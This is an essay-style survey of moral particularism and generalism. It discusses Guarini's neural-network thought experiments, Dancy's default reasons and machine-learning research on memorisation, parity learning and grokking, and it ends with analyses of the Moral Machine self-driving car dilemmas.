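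The modified test still works if one contributor changes how much another contributes. Defending one's own life counts toward permissibility, and it may also reduce how much killing contributes to impermissibility. Removing self-defence then changes how much killing contributes, but killing still counts toward impermissibility.

The test fails if one contributor disables another. In the holist's account of the borrowed book, the theft counts against returning the book to the friend and also stops the loan from counting in favour. Someone testing the loan would have to remove the theft because it is a contributor and keep it because it is a disabler. Guarini sees this difficulty and concludes that, to a first approximation, contributors cannot also be enablers or disablers.

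This is a large concession, because features that do both jobs provide some of the most persuasive examples of holism, and a test that works only without them cannot count as evidence against it. The tester could instead keep the theft in place and compare a case with the loan to a case without it. In the holist's formula from earlier, 2L(1 − S) − S, the score for a stolen book is −1 with or without the loan, so the loan contributes nothing. For a book the friend owns, the loan raises the score from 0 to 2. This method handles disablers, but it gives a separate answer for each context. An isolation test cannot settle in advance whether those answers always agree in direction, so that has to be checked feature by feature.

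### Three ways out of a cave

Dancy rejects isolation tests and identifies default reasons by what needs explaining. If a feature counts in its default direction, that needs no explanation. If it counts in another direction, or stops counting, something in the context must explain the change. If a feature with no default gives someone a reason, that also needs explaining.

Guarini thinks this test can go wrong even for killing. Suppose someone says that Jill killed Jack and that this was permissible. Most people would ask for an explanation, and they might learn that she saved her own life and the lives of others. That explains the verdict, but not whether the killing still counted against the action or the other facts kept it from counting. When Guarini suggests to colleagues that it still counted, they often press him to explain why.

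He answers with three cases in which a large man has accidentally become stuck in the only exit from a cave, trapping many people inside.

- In Case 1, the people can get out only by killing him. They kill him, and everyone else is saved.
- In Case 2, they can get out by wounding him gravely but not fatally. They do so, and everyone is saved.
- In Case 3, they only have to ask him to exert himself a little. He does, and everyone leaves unhurt.

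Morally, Case 1 is more like Case 2 than like Case 3. Someone who doubted whether the killing was permissible might find it helpful to consider the wounding first. Guarini says it would be almost perverse to argue that they may kill the man because they may ask him to move.

He explains these similarities by what counts against each action. In the first two cases, the killing and the wounding count against acting, though saving many people outweighs them. In the third, nothing counts against asking the man to move. With invented values of 10 for saving everyone, −6 for killing and −4 for grave wounding, the three cases score 4, 6 and 10, so the killing is closer to the wounding than to the request. If saving many people disabled the killing as a reason against acting, Case 1 would score 10, the same as Case 3. If it made the killing count in favor of acting, Case 1 would score even higher.

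The comparison gives a reason to think that killing keeps its default direction in Case 1. But people who had assumed that the good outcome cancelled that direction needed an explanation before they could accept this. According to Dancy's test, a default reason that counts in its default direction should not need an explanation.

Dancy's best answer is to distinguish asking what makes the killing count against the action from asking for evidence that it still does. The cave cases supply such evidence without identifying a further fact about the cave that makes killing count, and there may be no such fact. The test concerns only explanations that identify one.

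Chappell used the following example against Dancy. If a patient inhales chloroform and loses consciousness, a doctor asks for no further explanation, because chloroform usually does this. If the patient passes out after inhaling honey vapour, the doctor has many questions. Both cases might puzzle a layman, but his puzzlement does not show that chloroform behaved unusually. Dancy could likewise say that only what puzzles a competent moral judge is relevant to the test.

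With this answer, the test may still describe what a default reason is, but it is much less useful for finding one. Someone unsure whether the killing in the cave still counts would have to know what a competent judge finds unsurprising, and competent judges may disagree about that. Guarini's comparison of cases helps her more.

Guarini recognises that the cave cases are not evidence against moderate holism. A moderate holist can agree that the killing in Case 1 counts against the action and still think that some other context would cancel or reverse what killing contributes. Guarini differs from her in expecting a usable list of those contexts.

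### Tendencies that learners need but cannot list

Toward the end of the argument, Guarini describes a position between particularism and generalism. It combines three claims:

- A mathematical description of a judge's state space shows that some features have strong tendencies to count in particular directions.
- Computational and empirical evidence shows that nobody could master a space of that complexity without such tendencies.
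- Nobody can give a usable list, in ordinary language, of the conditions that enable, disable, amplify or attenuate those features.

Guarini asks whether this would be particularism or generalism. Good judgment would depend on something general, as generalists say, but people could not state it in a form they could reason with, as particularists say. Almost everyone in the debate had assumed that moral generalities must be sentences. A tendency in the arrangement of a state space is general without being a sentence, so he thinks mathematical tools could show philosophers a possibility they had overlooked.

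According to Guarini, Dancy would also deny that default directions are in any way necessary. But the necessity in the second claim concerns learning. Perhaps no one can become a good judge without expecting killing to count against an action. Dancy could accept this and still deny that morality guarantees that killing always counts against an action, so he is closer to the middle position than Guarini suggests.

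According to Chappell, Dancy himself allowed that particularism and generalism might both be extremes, with the truth between them. Dancy had considered a proposal by Margaret Little and Mark Lance that moral explanations rely on assumptions about what is normally the case. He denied that such assumptions are principles, because he held that a principle must determine and explain the moral status of every action, be learnable, and guide people in new cases. Strong tendencies with unlisted exceptions would also fail this definition. Chappell objects that it is too demanding, since even Elizabeth Anscombe, an arch-generalist in Chappell's view, did not believe in principles that settle every case. On Chappell's looser definition, a rule that explains most actions and guides people in many new cases is a principle, so the middle position is a form of generalism.

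Whether the three claims are true matters more than the label, and Guarini says he has not shown that they are. He sees no reason to believe that they hold for his current network. Its cases contain so few phrases that a person could probably write down any exceptions. The claim about necessity would be the hardest to establish. An experimenter would have to train networks on verdicts in which no feature had a tendency and see whether any of them could judge new cases, because finding tendencies in more networks would not show that tendencies are necessary.

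Philosophers still disagree about whether some features can matter more than others without true generalisations. In *Debunking Moral Generalism*, Sukristiono (2025) argues that some features do matter more by their nature or role, so the moral landscape is not flat, but that particularism is still true.

### Horgan and Timmons on the frame problem

The philosophers Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons had already argued, in *Morphological rationalism and the psychology of moral judgment* (2007), that people use general moral knowledge without consciously applying it. They were replying to the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who thinks that people mostly judge by gut feeling and invent their reasons afterwards. Horgan and Timmons hold that the information in moral principles is part of the standing structure of a person's mind and operates automatically. A principle can help cause her judgment without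 her reciting it, so the reasons she gives later may be the real ones.

They support this by pointing out that people feel no jarring gap between making a moral judgment and giving reasons for it. That is weak evidence against Haidt, because someone who unknowingly invented her reasons would feel no gap either.

*What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?* (2009) bases its argument on a long-standing problem in cognitive science. Many researchers had treated thinking as the manipulation of mental representations by rules like those in a computer program. The frame problem, or relevance problem, is how such a system could work out which of its many representations matter to the current task.

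Suppose a woman is due to collect a friend from hospital and her car won't start. She sees at once that she will be late and ought to phone, without first checking whether the breakdown affects her beliefs about the price of bread or the capital of Peru. A program that checked every belief would take far too long. To skip the irrelevant ones, it would need a way to recognise them, and adding rules for that would raise the same problem again. Churchland used a similar argument about speed against the view that people find and apply moral rules in real time.

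Horgan and Timmons conclude that the frame problem lends support to the claims that exceptionless general principles do not fully capture moral norms and that people can master those norms anyway. The second claim resembles the starting point of Guarini's thought experiment, in which a network masters cases that no usable list of conditions covers.

Horgan and Timmons also explain this mastery by structure instead of explicit rules. In *Illuminating Reasons*, an outline for a book, they draw on *Connectionism and the Philosophy of Psychology* (1996), by Horgan and John Tienson. Horgan and Tienson argued that planning and updating one's beliefs must depend on standing mental structure that automatically takes a vast amount of background information into account. Horgan and Timmons compare this with getting a joke, which requires a listener to appreciate many facts at once without bringing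 most of them to mind.

Their moral example is Nicholas, a professor who is leaving his office to finish an overdue article when he sees a struggling student coming up the stairs. The student has an exam the next day and needs to pass the course to graduate. Nicholas turns back to help, almost without hesitation. He has not rehearsed a principle, but if someone asked for one, he could say that when something as important as a student's future is at stake, it is better, all else equal, to help than to keep a much less important commitment.

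Horgan and Timmons call their view a qualified form of generalism, because principles guide judgment but have exceptions and nobody can apply them by rote. How close this is to Guarini's view depends on whether Nicholas could list the conditions that "all else equal" covers. If he could, he would have something like a contributory standard. If the list would never end, his principle would be closer to one of Dancy's default reasons, or to a tendency in Guarini's middle position.

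The frame problem does not settle whether Guarini's implicit standards or Dancy's defaults are right. It creates difficulties for a mind that searches through explicit rules, and both accounts avoid such a search. It also gives little support to the claim that no exceptionless principle captures moral norms. A utilitarian can agree that people could never get through a day by calculating what to do, and still hold that the right action is always the one that produces the most happiness.

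## 2017 to 2026: Memorising, generalising and rules in which no feature has a default direction

Guarini held that a learner who takes no default directions from old cases to new ones can only be a lookup table. That claim can be checked against research on how networks learn. Most of this research concerns pictures, arithmetic or ordinary text rather than moral cases, but Guarini's claim is about learning in general.

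### Three ways to use old cases

Twenty yes/no features give 1,048,576 possible cases. A learner that has seen 1,000 of them and stores them in an exact-match table, which is the lookup table in Guarini's argument, cannot classify the other 1,047,576.

A nearest-neighbour learner keeps the same table but copies the verdict of the most similar stored case, for example the one that differs from the new case in the fewest features. It gave the wrong verdict on the promise broken to spare a friend embarrassment, but it does give a verdict on every case.

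Other learners use the old cases to choose a rule for combining features, and can then discard the cases. Guarini's network, for example, held only weights after training. Such a rule may add up a fixed contribution from each feature or let the features interact.

### Why every learner needs a bias

Nearest-neighbour learning works only if similar cases usually have the same verdict. Every method of judging new cases depends on some assumption of this kind, as David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer showed in the 1990s with results known as the no-free-lunch theorems.

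*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the theorems with someone who wants to predict whether a bowl of oats will be tasty from its temperature, colour and smell. If each feature has two values, there are eight kinds of bowl and 256 ways of labelling them "tasty" or "not tasty". Suppose she has tried six kinds and disliked them all. Four labellings of the other two kinds are still possible. Whatever she predicts, she will be right about both kinds under one labelling, about one kind under two labellings, and about neither under the last. Every method therefore gets half its predictions right on average across the four labellings, which is no better than tossing a coin.

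This average treats all the labellings as equally likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because the bowls she has tried then carry no information about the others. They accept the more modest lesson that any procedure for classifying new cases from data alone must have an inductive bias, which favours some labellings over others before the data arrive. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) applies this lesson to scientists who choose methods by testing them on held-out data. The scientists' preference for such tests also corresponds to a bias about which functions are likely to be true.

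The theorems don't say which bias a learner must have, and expecting each feature to keep its direction is only one possibility.

### Learning a rule without default directions

Under a parity rule, such as the one about the two nurses, an action is permissible only if an odd number of certain features are present. A hallway light with several switches works the same way. Flipping any switch changes the light, but no switch has a fixed "on" position, because each position's effect depends on how the other switches are set.

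Suppose there are twenty features, at least two of them relevant to the verdict. For any relevant feature, the other nineteen can form 524,288 contexts. Adding the feature makes the action permissible in exactly half of these contexts and impermissible in the other half, so no feature has a default direction.

A learner who expects a parity rule, but doesn't know which features are relevant, can still work it out from a few cases. Take three features, and let r₁, r₂ and r₃ each be 1 if that feature is relevant and 0 if it is not. She learns three verdicts:

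- Features 1 and 2 present: permissible, so r₁ + r₂ is odd.
- Features 2 and 3 present: impermissible, so r₂ + r₃ is even.
- All three present: impermissible, so r₁ + r₂ + r₃ is even.

Comparing the first and third lines shows that r₃ = 1. The second line then gives r₂ = 1, and the first gives r₁ = 0. The action is therefore permissible if exactly one of features 2 and 3 is present, which determines the answer in the five cases she has not seen.

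A parity rule for twenty features has twenty unknowns, so twenty cases are enough to determine all 1,048,576 verdicts, provided that none of the twenty verdicts follows from the others. If the cases arrive at random, a learner needs about 22 on average. Parity rules for twenty features have a VC dimension of 20, compared with 21 for additive rules. Choosing among rules without default directions therefore takes about as many cases as choosing among rules in which every direction is fixed.

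A nearest-neighbour learner would do badly here. If all twenty features are relevant, changing any one of them reverses the verdict. A learner that had stored every case except one would get the missing case wrong, because that case's twenty closest neighbours all have the opposite verdict.

### How much parity helps the holist

The parity example shows that a learner can lack default directions without being a lookup table. But generalists can easily reply that parity is itself a short total rule. Anyone who has learned it can state that an action is permissible if an odd number of the listed features are present, and can use this as a premise. The example therefore doesn't support a holist who denies every generality. A believer in parity would hold the opposite of Ross's view, accepting a total standard and rejecting fixed directions. Parity is also a hopeless account of morality, because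 adding any relevant fact to any case would reverse the verdict.

In principle, someone could learn a morality that had neither default directions nor a short rule. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, point out that the guarantees of learning theory depend on how flexible a set of rules is as a whole, not on how simple each rule is. A small set can consist entirely of complicated rules. Suppose a learner considers only 1,024 rules, each a random list of 1,048,576 verdicts, and one of them is correct. Each labelled case eliminates about half of the remaining wrong rules, so fifteen cases would nearly always leave only the correct one. She could then judge every case, although her rule would fill a book and no feature would have more than a slight default direction.

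Conversely, a short formula can be impossible to learn in this sense. Sterkenburg's *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* gives the example of sine curves with a single adjustable number. For every size, there is a set of cases that these curves can label in every possible way, so their VC dimension is infinite. Whether people can learn a morality is therefore a different question from whether they can state it briefly.

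The learner's list of 1,024 rules has to include the correct one before she has seen any cases, which would be an extraordinary coincidence unless something had put it there. For a human learner, that might be evolution or an earlier stage of her upbringing. An extreme holist can avoid the lookup table this way, but only by supposing that the learner had most of her moral knowledge before she started.

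### Why gradient training finds large parities hard

The learner who solved the equations knew that the rule was a parity. That information is not available to a network trained by gradient descent, a method that makes small adjustments to the network's weights.

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) explains why the lack of default directions makes parity hard to learn. Suppose the verdict depends on the parity of features 1, 2 and 3. Someone who guesses features 1, 2 and 4 has two of the three right, but her rule agrees with the correct verdict in exactly half of all cases. Every other wrong guess does equally badly, so she gets no sign that she is close. If the features had default directions, each would predict the verdict slightly better than chance, and training could build on that.

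Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on parities of two, three or four features hidden among ten, twenty or thirty. Every kind learned these rules within 100,000 steps in at least some runs, though a few needed larger batches of examples. Accuracy typically stayed near chance for a long time and then rose quickly. The researchers found that training had been strengthening the weights on the relevant features all along, without visibly affecting the error. With thirty features there are more than a billion possible cases, so most cases in the final test were new to the network.

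Guarini's middle position includes the claim that learners need strong tendencies, and this experiment is close to the one needed to test it. These networks judged new cases correctly under rules in which no feature had a tendency, so the claim does not hold for all networks.

A weaker version of it still holds, because the number of training steps rises steeply with the number of relevant features. In *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) proved that a standard form of gradient descent fails on large parities unless it runs for exponentially many steps. A network can represent the rule with just one more hidden unit than there are relevant features, so the failure is in the training. With ordinary settings, their proof covers only parities of several hundred features or more, but they report that moderately large ones are already hard for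 networks to learn.

The result also depends on the starting weights. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning High-Degree Parities*, showed that a network can efficiently learn the parity of all its inputs if each starting weight takes one of two opposite values, but that enough random variation in those weights prevents this. The starting weights are thus part of the network's inductive bias. Training can also fail without getting stuck at a false solution. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) describes a tree-shaped model in which a route to the correct parity always exists but may be very hard to find from a half-learned state.

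If a network trained in the usual way learned to judge moral cases, this would be some evidence that the verdicts did not resemble a parity of many features. The features might have default directions, or they might interact only in small groups. The network's success alone would not show which, because networks can also learn parities of a few features.

### Networks that fit random labels

A network can also act almost exactly like a lookup table. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained image classifiers on a collection of small pictures in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. They then gave the training pictures random labels, so that there was nothing general to learn, and trained the same networks again. One network, with about 1.65 million adjustable numbers, reached the following accuracy without any of the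 usual measures against overfitting:

| Labels | Training pictures | New pictures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | 100% | 9.78% |

Guessing would give 10 per cent accuracy. Training on random labels took only a few times as long as training on the correct ones. On a larger collection of more than a million pictures in 1,000 classes, a network fitted 95.2 per cent of the random labels.

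So a network large enough to store every training case may still generalise, as this one did when trained on the correct labels. The large number of weights in Guarini's network therefore doesn't show that it merely stored its cases.

When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks fitted all the wrong ones and still did better than chance on new pictures. The networks had both memorised exceptions and learned a pattern. Even when all the labels are random, a network does more than memorise them. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that the weights come to reflect the main ways the pictures vary, which can help the network when it later learns from new pictures.

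It is still unclear why such networks generalise. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, the usual explanation is that, among all the functions that fit the training data, training tends to produce simple ones. They object that what counts as simple depends on the language used to describe the functions. They also know of no theorem connecting the simplicity of a single function with success on new cases. If researchers don't know what bias makes networks successful in general, they cannot assume that a bias towards features with constant directions explains a network's moral verdicts.

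### From stored answers to computed ones

In modular addition, numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. On a twelve-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. Adding 9 to each of the twelve hours produces every answer exactly once, so knowing that one of the numbers is 9 doesn't help predict the answer. Modular addition therefore has no default directions, and with only two numbers on the clock, it is the same rule as the one about the two nurses.

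In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on tables for addition, division and other operations modulo 97. Each number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the inputs indicated that 5 came between 4 and 6. A network trained on half of the division table got almost every training answer right within 1,000 steps, but took nearly a million to reach the same accuracy on the other half. The researchers called this late generalisation "grokking".

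One of their operations is a good model of holism. The network has to divide the first number by the second if the second is odd, and subtract the second from the first if it is even. The role of the first number depends on its context, yet networks learned to apply the operation to new pairs. They never learned to do this with another operation, x³ + xy² + y, even when trained on 95 per cent of the table. They memorised the training answers without finding the rule, although the rule is short.

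Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a network did addition modulo 113 after training on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network represented each number as a position on a circle, as on a clock face, and added two numbers by combining their rotations. It did this at five frequencies, each with a different amount of rotation between one number and the next, and gave the highest score to the answer that matched at all five.

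To check this account, Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the network's outputs, which reduced it to guessing. Removing all the other frequencies slightly improved its performance. They then used the same method to follow the training:

| Training passes | What happened inside the network | Accuracy on new pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 1,400 | It stored the training answers | Low |
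| 1,400 to 9,400 | The circular method developed alongside the stored answers | Low |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The stored answers faded | Rose to nearly 100% |

Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the network kept answering the training pairs correctly, but the way it produced those answers changed. Over this period, removing the five frequencies damaged the answers more and more. A network can therefore reach a correct verdict on a known case either by recalling a stored answer or by computing one, and an experimenter may need to look inside the network to tell which.

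The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes grokking as a competition between memorising and a general method. The experimenters used weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training. The general method can produce the same answers with smaller weights, so it eventually replaces memorising. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports training networks on 1,882 of the 9,409 pairs for addition modulo 97, and notes that networks trained on a larger share of the pairs generalise without the long delay.

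Even 1,882 pairs are a fifth of the whole table. A fifth of the possible cases with twenty yes/no features would be about 210,000, far more than anyone could consider one by one. In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) proved that networks early in training need at least a constant fraction of all the pairs to do well on modular addition, but that far fewer can be enough later in training. These experiments show that networks can learn a rule without default directions, but not that they could learn a moral rule of that kind from the number of cases a person meets.

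### When it pays to memorise

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that for some kinds of data the most accurate learner has to keep memorising, although the work described so far makes memorising look like a stage that a good learner leaves behind.

His argument concerns data with a long tail, in which a few kinds of example are common and many are rare. A collection of bird pictures might contain thousands of robins on lawns and a single picture of an unusual species half hidden by leaves. If the learner cannot work out that picture's label from the others, it can only store the label or ignore it. Storing it helps only if the species turns up again. One picture is not enough to tell whether it will, so the learner does best to store all such labels.

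Feldman calculated the effect of not memorising rare examples when a learner has 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 kinds. The second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on, so about 17 per cent of the examples are the only ones of their kind. A learner that fails to fit them has an error rate on new cases about 7 percentage points higher than that of the best possible learner.

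Feldman also proposed measuring memorisation by training the learner with and without a particular example and comparing how often it gets that example right. If it is right 95 per cent of the time with the example in the training set and 15 per cent of the time without it, the difference is 80 percentage points. He suggests treating a label as memorised if the difference is above some threshold, such as 50 points.

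A particularist might welcome this argument, because it suggests that a wise person needs a large memory for unusual cases as well as a grasp of general tendencies. But storing an example helps Feldman's learner by changing how it classifies other examples of the same kind, as in nearest-neighbour learning, rather than by giving it a table of exact matches. The argument also assumes that the learner cannot infer the rare labels from common cases, which generalists would dispute for morality. If a rare case only combines familiar features whose contributions are known, a person can work out the verdict without having stored it. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) adds that it is unclear how far such results apply to more typical datasets.

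*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare features can help a learner judge new combinations of them. If so, memory for past cases would help explain how someone judges a new one.

### Memorising and generalising in language models

Memorisation is harder to separate from generalisation in language models, which learn from huge collections of text. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) describes a common definition of memorisation that counts only text a model reproduces word for word. But according to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), models can also piece memories together from fuzzy duplicates, passages that partly overlap or closely resemble one another. A model could therefore give a memorised verdict on a moral case whose exact wording it had never seen.

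In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) distinguish unintended memorisation, the information a model contains about its particular training data, from generalisation, the information it contains about the process that generated the data. By training models on random data, which has no general patterns to learn, they estimated that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. As the training set grew, the models memorised until they reached capacity, then began to generalise while unintended memorisation fell.

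At that rate, the smallest models they trained, with 500,000 adjustable numbers, could hold about 1.8 million bits. A yes/no verdict takes one bit, so such a model could in principle store the verdicts on all 1,048,576 cases with twenty features. But the estimate depends on the models and how they are trained. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured only about 0.8 bits per adjustable number in its networks, which would leave room for fewer than half of the verdicts. At either rate, today's large language models have far more capacity than they would need to store all of them.

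A model can also use some of the same parts to memorise and to generalise. *Reason to Rote* (2025) studied language models that had memorised wrong answers to reasoning problems. The parts that produced those answers included the parts that solved the ordinary problems, so the models seemed to build their exceptions on top of a general method. The structure resembles that of a default reason with stored exceptions. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) reports that language models can generalise from facts they first learned by rote, though it also lists earlier work in which memorisation made models worse at new problems.

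The balance between memorising and generalising probably varies with the task. *Too Big to Think* (2025) cites evidence that memorisation helps more with knowledge tasks and generalisation more with reasoning tasks. Moral judgment seems to involve both, since someone may need to recall what usually follows from breaking a confidence and weigh that against a new consideration.

### Tests that tell storage from generalisation

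The simplest test holds out combinations of known features. The training cases might include lies told in business deals and jokes told in card games, but no lies told in card games. An exact-match table gives no answer for the missing combination. A learner that adds up a fixed contribution from each feature gives an answer, but the wrong one if lying counts differently in a game. Power and colleagues tested only new combinations, because every symbol in the held-out half of their tables also appeared in the training half.

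A held-out case is a poor test of generalisation if the training set contains a nearly identical case, as may have happened with Guarini's network. Experimenters can remove such near-duplicates and report accuracy separately for cases at different distances from the training set. If accuracy falls sharply with distance, the learner probably relies on similar cases it has memorised. For language models, searching for identical sentences is not enough, because it misses fuzzy duplicates. Feldman's method of retraining without the example is more direct, but it takes a lot of compute for large models, and similar examples may remain in the data.

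A minimal pair is two cases that differ in one fact that should change the verdict. For example, in one case Jill kills Jack while he is attacking her, and in the other she kills him after he has given up and turned to leave. A learner that relies on overall resemblance may give both cases the same verdict. It would still get about half of the individual cases right, so experimenters should count a pair as correct only if both verdicts are right. They should also include pairs that differ in something irrelevant, such as the names, to catch a learner that changes its verdict whenever the wording changes. They need new pairs here too, since a lookup table could pass if it had stored both cases.

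Minimal pairs show what a feature does in one context. A crossed design, which adds and removes the same feature in many contexts, can show whether the feature keeps its direction. Suppose a network gives an honest business deal a score of 3 and a dishonest one −2, while an honest move in a bluffing game scores 1 and a dishonest one 2. Lying lowers the score by 5 in the deal and raises it by 1 in the game. The difference between the two effects, 6, measures the interaction, and the change of sign shows that lying has changed direction. The experimenter needs to compare scores rather than verdicts, because lying might change direction without changing any verdict.

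With twenty features, each feature has 524,288 possible contexts, which is too many to test by hand, but an experimenter can estimate from a random sample how common exceptions are. If adding a killing lowers the score in all 200 randomly chosen contexts, she can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1.5 per cent of contexts are exceptions. Under a parity rule, about half of the 200 would be exceptions. Even so, 1.5 per cent of all contexts is more than 7,800, so she should also test the contexts in which a holist would expect the direction to change.

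## 2018 to 2026: Counting the interactions in human moral judgments

Testing whether a feature keeps its direction requires judgments of that feature in many contexts, far more than a small laboratory can collect. The Moral Machine website collected them by asking visitors what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. Because its designers had listed every feature in advance and millions of people took part, researchers could train a network on the answers and then try to write what it had learned as an ordinary formula.

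### Forty million choices about a car

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. In each dilemma, a self-driving car either stays on course and kills one group or swerves and kills another, and a visitor to the website clicks on the outcome she prefers. Each group has up to five members, chosen from twenty characters such as a girl, an old man, a pregnant woman, a criminal and a dog. Members may be passengers or pedestrians, and pedestrians may be crossing legally, illegally or where there is no signal.

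A session had 13 dilemmas. Twelve came from six types and the remaining one was random. Each type was built around one difference: humans or pets, young or old, women or men, fit or large people, higher or lower status, and more or fewer lives. Even without the random dilemmas, Awad and colleagues could generate about 26 million different ones.

They summarised the answers as average effects. For example, the probability of sparing young characters was 49 percentage points higher than the probability of sparing old ones, averaged over all the other features. The other strong preferences were for humans over pets and for saving more lives.

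An average of this kind cannot show whether a feature's effect has the same direction in every context. If youth raised a character's chances by 60 points in nine contexts out of ten and lowered them by 50 points in the tenth, the average would also be 49 points.

The four formulas about killing in self-defence agreed on every verdict, so only exact scores could have distinguished them. The data can provide scores as well as verdicts. If 90 per cent of people save a group in one dilemma and 60 per cent save it in another, a researcher can treat those percentages as scores and measure the interaction between two features.

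### Models that only add

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) describes each character by abstract features such as "female", "old" and "doctor". In its model, each respondent gives every feature a fixed weight, and the value of an outcome is the sum of the weights of everyone it saves. The larger the difference in value between the two outcomes, the more likely she is to choose the one with the higher value. For any single respondent, this is atomism on the strong conception, because a feature always adds the same amount.

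Thirteen answers give little information about one person's weights, so Kim and colleagues used a hierarchical Bayesian model. It assumes that each person's weights vary around their group's average, and estimates the group's and the individuals' weights together. It also estimates which weights tend to be correlated. For instance, someone who gives a high value to infants probably gives a high value to pregnant women too.

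Kim and colleagues tested the model on respondents from a pool of 10,000, using each person's first eight answers to predict the last five. It predicted better than versions that left out the abstract features, the differences between people or the group, and its accuracy rose as they added respondents. In a separate sample of 22,451 American judgments, people took longer over the dilemmas that the model scored as close to even, which suggests that its scores reflect how hard a choice feels. But they compared additive models only with other additive models, so their results do not show how much including interactions would have improved the predictions.

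*Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* (2020) reports that a neural network trained on up to 2,000 simulated respondents predicted choices better than a Bayesian model when the respondents' weights had a skewed distribution, which the Bayesian model wrongly assumed to be normal. The simulated respondents chose by Kim and colleagues' additive formula, so their choices contained no interactions. The result is about how values vary across a population and isn't evidence on whether real people's reasons interact.

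### Using a network to find missing terms

In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) trained a network on 15,226,477 human decisions about which of two groups of pedestrians an empty car should kill. Their starting formula had 22 weights, one for each of the twenty characters, one for swerving and one for crossing illegally. The network used the same information but had more than three thousand parameters.

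Researchers usually improve a formula by looking at the cases where its predictions are furthest from the data. With millions of dilemmas, though, the largest gaps will mostly be ones where the noise happened to be large. If y is the observed answer, f the true pattern, g the formula's prediction and σ² the variance of the noise, then the average of (y − g)² equals the average of (f − g)² plus σ².

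In one dilemma, the car was heading for four people, with a dog and three cats in the other lane, and 99.4 per cent of 649 respondents apparently chose to kill the people. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11.3 and 25.5 per cent did so. The formula predicted 11.5 per cent for the first dilemma and the network predicted 16.8 per cent, so the fault was probably in the recorded answers rather than the formula.

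Agrawal and colleagues therefore compared the formula with the network's predictions instead of with the data. The network had learned from all the dilemmas together, so one strange result hardly affected it. The method works once the network's errors are small compared with the noise in the data. They called it scientific regret minimisation, because it penalises a formula only for errors that a better model could have avoided.

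The largest disagreements involved a person crossing illegally and an animal crossing legally. In an earlier version of the study, *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019), one such dilemma was a choice between saving a pregnant woman and saving a cat. The formula predicted that 41 per cent of people would save the woman, the network predicted 80 per cent, and 78 per cent did. The formula's penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally outweighed the small difference between its values for a woman and a cat. The researchers added a term that favours humans in any choice between humans and animals.

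A second cluster of disagreements concerned young and old people. This contrast and the one in the first cluster were among the six types the Moral Machine's designers had used, so Agrawal and colleagues added all six. In the second round, they added contrasts the designers had not used, such as doctors versus other people. In the third and fourth rounds, they let each contrast depend on the signal, the car's direction, and both together.

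They tested every version on dilemmas that were not in its training data. The table gives accuracy and the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen "save the left" decision higher than a randomly chosen "save the right" one.

| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Values for the characters only | 71.9% | 0.779 |
| With penalties for swerving and crossing illegally | 75.6% | 0.814 |
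| With the six contrasts | 76.0% | 0.823 |
| With further contrasts | 76.4% | 0.825 |
| With two-way combinations | 76.4% | 0.829 |
| With three-way combinations | 76.8% | 0.830 |
| Neural network | 76.8% | 0.833 |
| Lookup table of majority answers | 80.4% | 0.890 |

The final formula matched the network's accuracy and came close on AUC. The lookup table stores the majority answer to each dilemma, and the researchers scored it on those same answers, so it was bound to do well. If only one person had seen a dilemma, the table would always match that person's answer. Its lead therefore does not show that the network missed interactions worth 3.6 points.

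Adding everything beyond the two penalties raised accuracy by only 1.2 points, so a purely additive formula predicts most of what is predictable here. But accuracy changes only when a model's prediction crosses 50 per cent, and most dilemmas did not depend on the missing terms. In those that did, such as the one with the pregnant woman and the cat, the additive formula could be wrong by nearly 40 points.

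In the earlier version, the network outperformed the additive formulas only when it had roughly 100,000 decisions to learn from. A psychologist with a few thousand decisions would have concluded that the additive formula was better, even though it missed real patterns.

### What the formula contains

The number of interactions depends on which variables describe the cases. If the variables are the twenty characters, "everyone on this side is human and everyone on that side is an animal" is at least a twenty-way interaction, because it depends on which characters are present and which are absent. It becomes a single term if the contrast has its own variable.

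Agrawal and colleagues also searched without such names. They started with 1,562 terms, including two-way and three-way combinations of the original inputs, and repeatedly discarded those with no clear effect. A model with the remaining 181 terms had an accuracy of 75.8 per cent and an AUC of 0.819. The formula with six named contrasts did better with 28 weights. This supports Clark's view that a good label can make a pattern much easier to find, although here people supplied the labels after a network had found the pattern without them.

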